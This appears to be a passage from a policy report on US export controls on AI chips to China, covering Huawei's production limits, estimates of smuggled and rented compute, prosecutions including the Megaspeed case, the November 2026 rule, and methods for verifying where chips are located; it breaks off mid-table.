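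News from late 2026 suggests that Epoch AI may have overestimated Chinese HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips are usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and that in one test they performed more like the previous generation. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping HBM from a source it did not name.

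The shortage has also raised the price of Huawei's chips. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that the price of the Ascend 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months, to more than $37,000. At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed, Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the 950DT, and at $37,000 it offers more than six times as much. But high memory prices help CXMT, whose profits from ordinary memory give it more money to expand into HBM (Wang, *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, 2026).

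McGuire reached similar results in December 2025, estimating Huawei's 2026 output at under 3% of Nvidia's, or about 4% on aggressive assumptions. Both studies relied on the two companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Even so, ordinary errors would not close so large a gap. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, 18 times as many Chinese wafers go to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

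### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking equipment may do more lasting harm to China's chip industry than controls on chips. The first Trump administration introduced the equipment controls, and the Biden administration expanded them. Without EUV lithography machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this lead through 2030 because Chinese EUV machines probably won't be ready before then.

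Huawei could compensate with larger chips, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly and 70% of small phone chips of 137 square millimetres work, then the share of working 800-square-millimetre chips is

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

The same formula gives 18% for the processors in Huawei's 910C and 35% for the smaller ones in the 950. The 70% is only an illustration, but the calculation may explain why Huawei made its new processors smaller. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, which Huawei obtained through an intermediary despite the controls, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. As a result, Huawei's newest chip has less raw computing power than the one it replaces.

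Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processors on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. Most of the bonding machines this needs are outside the export controls, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei is using the method in phone chips first and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, about two years after Nvidia's. So the controls have steered Chinese engineering towards methods that need fewer restricted tools. It is too early to tell whether stacking will work for large, hot AI processors.

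### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published two estimates of China's total compute in 2026. The first adds up the supply.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
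| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth to a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers had sold by then. The two largest uncertainties are smuggling and renting, which are both ways around the controls. Many of Huawei's own chips also contain foreign processors and memory.

The second ChinaTalk article works backwards from demand. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. Assuming that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them, plus 128,000 for training. The article then assumes that only 20% of China's whole stock is in use, since many chips are idle, in transit or awaiting installation:

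(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This match with the supply estimate is weak confirmation, because the answer depends heavily on the assumed 20%. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. The article defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the figure it divides by 20% has already been raised to cover idle time. Dividing the number of chips actually running, including those used for training, by 20% would give about 1.4 million.

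The supply estimate fits better with Epoch AI's figures. Excluding chips rented abroad, it comes to 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is 10%, and its ownership data, which omit smuggled chips, give 5%. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials were counting 16-bit operations, which the reader did not specify. China therefore most plausibly had between 1 and 2 million chips inside the country at the time, with perhaps another million rented abroad.

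### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This compares release methods rather than countries, but Chinese companies make many of the leading open models.

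Other measures show almost no gap. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). However, Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Fable 5, in June. A small difference in scores can correspond to several months of progress, so a lag in months is more informative than a percentage.

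Why did such a large shortage of compute leave such a small lag? Suppose that the compute of the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, as in earlier estimates. Together they improve the frontier as much as a 15-fold annual increase in compute would. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and a developer with a seventh of the compute but equally good methods would be behind by

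log 7 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.72 years

or almost nine months. Even a 25-fold disadvantage, roughly Huawei's against Nvidia, would cost only about 14 months. If efficiency improves faster than 3-fold a year, the delays are shorter. This is a rough calculation, and it ignores distillation and differences in how each country divides its compute. Still, it suggests that a lag of seven or eight months is about what a serious compute shortage should produce, not a sign that compute hardly matters.

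Chinese developers say they are short of compute. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Companies have reasons to distort such statements. Complaining may help a developer get government permission to import chips, while ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs understate how much compute they use to look efficient and avoid scrutiny. The companies' purchases are better evidence of a shortage. They pay three times the former price for H200 servers and order millions of weaker Nvidia cards even though their government wants them to buy Chinese chips.

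### Do the controls hold China back or help it replace American chips?

McGuire thinks the controls are working and should stay. In this view, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so hardware is the one large American advantage. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as their Chinese counterparts in AI data centres, which McGuire attributes mainly to China's lack of chips. Exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than its own annual chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress slower, harder and more expensive.

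Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, and their money and experience will make Huawei a stronger competitor. American firms would lose revenue (China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's before the controls), and the American government would lose the influence that comes from China's dependence on American chips. Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate China's market for AI servers, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026). One forecast goes further and has homegrown accelerators supplying 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to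 supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

This argument is most convincing for software. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from years of work with leading AI companies, which find faults and help fix them. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, because the controls push more of their work onto its chips. The chip shortage may also have helped Chinese models spread abroad. DW reports that Chinese firms responded to the controls by focusing on open models built with "good enough" technology.

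But market share is a poor measure of how well Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's. Huawei and its Chinese rivals could supply 90% of the Chinese market because Nvidia has left it, while their customers still have far fewer chips than they want. The argument also works better for finished chips than for the equipment and components used to make them. Selling China H200s might reduce demand for Huawei's chips, but selling it EUV machines or HBM would let Huawei make more chips. A government could consistently allow H200 sales and ban sales of EUV machines and HBM.

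The events of 2026 weakened both sides' arguments. McGuire had judged that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing then got permission to buy a much better chip and restricted that too, so it apparently wants independence enough to accept considerable harm to its own AI companies. This also undermines the case for selling chips to China to keep it dependent. Tang and Tran had warned in February that the H200 policy was not changing China's plans and might only supply China until its own factories could produce more.

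### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without the controls. The first rule came less than two months before ChatGPT's release, so there is almost no earlier period of the AI boom to compare with. China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since 2015 and might have favoured Huawei anyway. Chinese cloud companies might also have invested less than American ones for other reasons, such as having fewer business customers willing to pay for AI. No other country is a good comparison, because none combines China's talent and market with free access to chips.

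The seven-month lag therefore does not show how much the controls have held Chinese developers back. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have been level with American ones, or they might have trailed by five months because they started later. The controls might equally have caused a larger lag, which distillation and rented chips then reduced. Huawei's rising sales do not show that the controls created a competitor either, because no one knows how fast Huawei would have grown without them, when it could have bought foreign memory and equipment but Nvidia could also have sold freely in China.

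Prices give partial evidence of what the controls did. HBM became scarce worldwide in 2026, so the shortage alone does not show their effect. But Popa reports that Chinese firms buying restricted HBM through unofficial channels can pay several times the usual price. Buyers elsewhere face the same shortage without paying this premium, so most of it is probably due to the controls. H200 prices are harder to interpret because Beijing's import limits also raise them. Overall, prices are good evidence that the controls make hardware scarcer and more expensive in China, but they are little help in estimating how much better Chinese models would be without the controls.

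The effects of the controls should be clearer after 2026. Huawei has relied heavily on memory that China bought before the controls took effect, so the full effect of the December 2024 rule has yet to appear. If Chinese models fall further behind once the stockpile is gone, and imports, smuggling and renting compute overseas do not make up the shortfall, the case that compute holds them back will be stronger.

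## Records of chip smuggling, overseas renting and enforcement

Whether smuggling and overseas renting can make up China's shortfall depends on their scale, which nobody records directly. Smugglers bring restricted chips into China in violation of US law. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries without importing the chips, and US rules generally allowed such renting until November 2026.

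### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

The study estimates the number of smuggled chips twice, once from diversion out of the legal supply chain and once from resale to users in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two totals should roughly agree.

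Epoch AI listed chip diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had made public. The smallest involved a college student and six chips. Together, the cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about 90% of the H100-equivalent total: servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000) and chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000).

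Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, and raises it because much smuggling goes unnoticed. Its central assumption is that the authorities and the press have detected 25% of smuggled compute, with a range of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured this rate. Epoch AI based it partly on its estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

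These adjustments give a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion. At a 25% detection rate, Epoch AI must in effect be counting about

530,000 × 0.25 ≈ 132,000

of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents as having reached China. Dividing by other detection rates shows how far the total moves.

| Detection rate | Total if 132,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
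|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 165,000 | 350,000 |

The total varies eightfold between the lowest and highest rates, and Epoch AI says the evidence is not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth. A note in the study gives 60% as the top of the range instead, which would raise the lowest total to 220,000.

The resale estimate avoids the detection rate but needs other guesses. It follows a method that Grunewald and Fist developed at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, which multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 for that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives,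 for 2024,

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The full model adds variation between sellers and covers 2025 as well. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

To combine the two estimates, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a value from each and averages them, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging raises the median to 660,000. It also produces an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either original. That would be reasonable if the two estimates had unrelated errors, but some cases appear in both and both depend on a small number of press investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

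### Other estimates and trade records

Earlier estimates are lower but well within this range.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | Not covered | 103,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents but 23% higher in number of chips. Much of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation. The agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

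Customs data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz examined a gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records that is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases in Epoch AI's database come to roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 170,000–200,000 H100-equivalents, or 25–30% of Epoch AI's median estimate. That share is plausible for one smuggling route among several, though differences in customs classification could also explain the gap.

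C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. It also searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through third countries.

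These sums are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The records are good evidence that restricted chips reach institutions the controls were meant to exclude, but they can't be scaled up to a national total.

### Charges and convictions

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, an employee, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, but Sun signed a plea agreement in September, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026).

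The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to an intermediary company. Prosecutors allege that most of the intermediary's orders ended up in China, but the only specific amount they give is $510 million of servers in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

On December 8 prosecutors unsealed an expanded indictment, announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China, and that Liaw arranged for more than 1,000 servers to go to Megaspeed. No court has yet tested these allegations. With this indictment, US law enforcement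 appears to have officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling for the first time, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

Given the new indictment, Epoch AI's count may include some chips twice, because it treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases with different suppliers. The overlap is probably small, since 1,000 servers with the usual eight chips each would hold 8,000 chips, compared with about 130,000 in the two cases together.

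Operation Gatekeeper, a separate investigation, has led to convictions. The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The US attorney called this the first conviction for diverting AI technology and said that more than $50 million in payments traced to China had funded the scheme, according to KEDT (2025). Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, with conspiracy. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports their arrests but no convictions.

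The headline value of a smuggling case can far exceed the value of the chips that arrived, as the Hsu case shows. Epoch AI's database, citing the plea deal, lists 1,776 chips as having reached China. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, they would be worth $44–53 million, about a third of the $160 million headline value. This supports Epoch AI's decision to discount the allegations heavily, although a single case is weak evidence.

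In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a California technology company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Epoch AI's study ends in 2025 and came out before this arrest, so the case may be part of the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI had to guess at.

### Renting chips abroad

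Chinese companies probably get more compute from overseas renting than from smuggling. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that they rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, while Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling is 660,000. A developer uploads its data and code to a foreign data centre, trains or runs the model there and downloads the result. No hardware enters China, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

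US law already required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and stayed in force when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule. Under this requirement, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner.

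In June 2026 BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators they could keep using their existing chips until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide", according to Holland & Knight (2026). The November rule also makes claims about the legal status of past renting arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. So although renting was generally legal, the government and the industry may still disagree about particular deals.

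The Diffusion Rule had no replacement until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the new rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The first of its two main parts requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

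The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for 16,000 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, and to chips whose owner later changes their use. To keep renting a million H100-equivalents without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unlinked data centres. The limit is therefore low enough to cover most large-scale renting, if data centres identify their customers correctly. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are exempt.

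The second part, which deals with smuggling, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the shipments.

Data centres that were already providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat should worry an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips much more than one that plans to keep running its old ones. Nvidia warned its customers about the legal risks of serving Chinese clients, according to Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

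Enforcement will also need help from the host countries. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Malaysia was already considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of high-performance chips. But in the same article, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister warns that the American rule will reduce demand for the region's data centres, so host governments have an economic reason to be lenient.

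The rule could also change quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which let the agency skip the usual advance notice and comment. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. AsiaOne notes that President Trump was about to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, and has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before such meetings. It is too early to know how many licences BIS will grant or how many data centres will comply.

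### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Epoch AI's database records the difference of 50,000. The missing chips don't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI allowed that none of them may have gone to China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has an opaque ownership structure with possible ties to China.

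The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia's general counsel later told lawmakers that US authorities asked Nvidia for records in late 2024 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*, 2026). BIS asked for many more in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026).

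*Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese firms rent US AI chips.

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for leaving Megaspeed off its trade blacklist and said four agencies had supported listing it, according to AsiaOne. His criticism made public a wider disagreement over China policy. When BIS released its new rule, it said the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Trump called both departments' views acceptable and said he had no plans to replace Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

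Jensen Huang returned as chief executive on November 23, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). On December 1, members of two House committees interviewed him for 11 hours behind closed doors. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. A senior Democrat quoted in *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (Gioino, 2026) said that by the end of the day Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up there through diversion. The committee's Republican majority said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling to the company.

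Two days later, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. This denial is about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if many of the chips were smuggled. He denied giving Alice Huang confidential information and told senators that diversion probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic.

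Nvidia puts some of the responsibility on the government, pointing out that Commerce never blacklisted Megaspeed or sent an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that an exporter needs a licence for a particular customer. Nvidia therefore blocked Megaspeed voluntarily. But it did so months after the authorities first asked for records, and its size gave it better information than almost anyone else had about where its chips were going. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. The December indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part in smuggling.

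### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

The US government has become more active against chip smugglers. According to the Department of Justice, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations by mid-November 2026. The department also reported an eighteenfold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export-control cases, not just chips, and the announcement gave no dollar amounts. The announcement came from two departments that were defending their record in the Megaspeed case.

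Dennis contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in four federal cases with BIS's much smaller budget. Staff and money affect how many foreign sites the agency can visit, how many licence applications it can check and how quickly it can follow up a suspicion. The November rule adds to all of this work because officials now have to find out who is using a data centre as well as who owns its chips.

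The Megaspeed investigation shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department was suspicious in 2024, inspectors visited in June 2025, and prosecutors first linked the company to smuggling charges in December 2026. Prosecutors date some of the alleged conspirators' messages to April 2025, when the department was already investigating. More inspectors might have helped, but they could not have settled the dispute over whether to blacklist the company.

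Companies can do some of the checking. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer, created a board committee on export controls, and developed software to help detect smuggling. Huang said in his Senate statement that no company could stop smuggling alone. C4ADS recommends checking who has the chips after a sale and strengthening cooperation between BIS and governments in the region. A seller loses revenue when it turns away a suspicious customer, so a regulator can't rely entirely on the seller's judgement.

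### Do the leaks defeat the controls?

Smuggling and renting have probably more than doubled the compute available to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's central estimates for legal imports and Chinese companies' own chips add up to about 1.36 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled and ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million rented brings the total to about 3 million, or 2.2 times as much.

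The effect on how far Chinese models trail American ones is smaller. If growing compute and better algorithms together advance the frontier as much as a 15-fold annual increase in compute, as in the previous section, then 2.2 times the compute is worth

log 2.2 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.3 years

or about three and a half months. Smuggling alone would be worth less than two. This calculation treats all the chips as if developers could pool them for frontier models, so it probably overstates the benefit. High H200 prices in China also suggest that smugglers cannot easily meet demand.

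Tighter rules could make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and thinks the American ban on the H20 was partly responsible. If the November rule cuts off renting, some Chinese customers may turn to smugglers. But to replace a million rented H100-equivalents quickly, smugglers would have to bring in more than Epoch AI thinks they did over those two years, so the rule could still reduce China's total compute.

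The leaks therefore weaken the current controls without defeating them, because the controls are meant to keep China behind and even a partial shortage helps do that. Leaks would do much more harm to a ban on large training runs. The 10^26 FLOP run from the first section needs about 29,000 H100s, less than 5% of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute. Most smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but the chips missing from Megaspeed alone would be enough for more than three such runs at once. The authorities would have to stop more than 95% of a smuggled supply this size to leave too few chips for even one run.

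## Technical tests of ways to verify where chips are and what they do

Nvidia had to check Megaspeed's sites to find that about 50,000 of the company's chips were unaccounted for. If chips could transmit proof of their location, such a gap would show up much sooner. An export-control agency mainly needs to know where a chip is. An authority that wants to limit large training runs also needs to know whether the chip belongs to a large cluster and what the cluster is computing. Location is the easiest of these to verify because installed chips rarely move, while their computations change all the time and developers want to keep them secret.

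### Locating a chip by its response time

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. A verifier can set up a trusted "landmark" server at a known place and have it send the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within

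10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

of the server. A landmark in Singapore that got this reply could rule out mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A landmark in Bangkok could not, because the southern tip of China's Yunnan province is only a little over 800 km away. It would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds.

Using several landmarks narrows the area further. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China but not which building it is in.

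*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) mentions a rudimentary prototype that worked on Nvidia's H100 but gives no measurements from it. It estimates the cost at under $1 million for the chips' built-in software (firmware) and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Ansari draws on the same earlier study but gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. Even $12.5 million a year is only about the price of 400 H100s.

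The method can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip can't reply. An attacker could add delay to make a chip's location less certain, use unusually fast connections to make the chip seem closer, or take over a landmark server. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could also answer in its place. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central register of chips and their sites, and more landmarks near countries with a high risk of smuggling. With a register, the authorities could also ask the owner of a chip why it had stopped replying.

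### A tighter check over 5G

Honest replies vary in how long they take, so the verifier has to allow for slow ones. Each millisecond of allowance lets an attacker hide about 100 km of extra fibre between the chip and its claimed location. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this allowance by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the AI chip. Replies then bypass the owner's computers, which are slow and under the owner's control. A licensed phone carrier would run a private 5G cell at each data centre.

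Ordinary 5G was useless for this because the slowest replies the verifier had to accept took 39 milliseconds longer than the fastest, so almost 4,000 km of extra fibre could go undetected. With a low-latency version of 5G, the difference was 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 km, and the verifier rejected every reply that had travelled through 300 km or more of extra fibre.

The design would also stop a chip from computing if it failed its checks, so a false alarm could stop an honest chip. The threshold rejects about one honest reply in a thousand, so 100,000 chips checked once a day would produce around 100 false alarms a day. An earlier proposal erased a chip's key after a failed check. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied that rule to their simulated replies, 11 of 20 honest chips lost their keys within 1,000 checks. They propose short permits instead, which lapse after a failed check and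 resume after the next success. With these permits, no honest chip stopped for longer than one check.

All these results come from simulations of a single chip in a cell with no other traffic, and nobody has built the hardware. The team described an important safeguard but did not simulate it: a comparison with the carrier's record of which cell the chip is using. The design could only protect future chips because the radio has to be part of the package.

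### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has a simpler tool in use called Fleet Intelligence, a small program that a data centre's operator installs on its servers. It sends Nvidia data on each chip's temperature, power use, errors and configuration. According to Nvidia, the program is free, cannot change the settings of the machines it monitors, and has public source code. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, a daily cryptographic check also confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware.

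Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for keeping data centres running well. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that its location feature, which Nvidia was introducing first on Blackwell chips, would also be optional for customers. Avellar and Grunewald say this feature relies on delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers.

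On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, but it gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia had reportedly already made a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Fleet Intelligence remains optional for other customers.

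The new requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, which was a neocloud outside the United States. But the tool monitored only a little over 100,000 chips in November, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that the operator controls the tool and can switch it off, so its value against a dishonest customer depends on what Nvidia does when the data stop arriving. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

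### Other checks on exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the US government could introduce within about a year, and rated ten of them. The table combines two kinds of video inspection.

| Check | Already in use? | Expected effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Yes | High |
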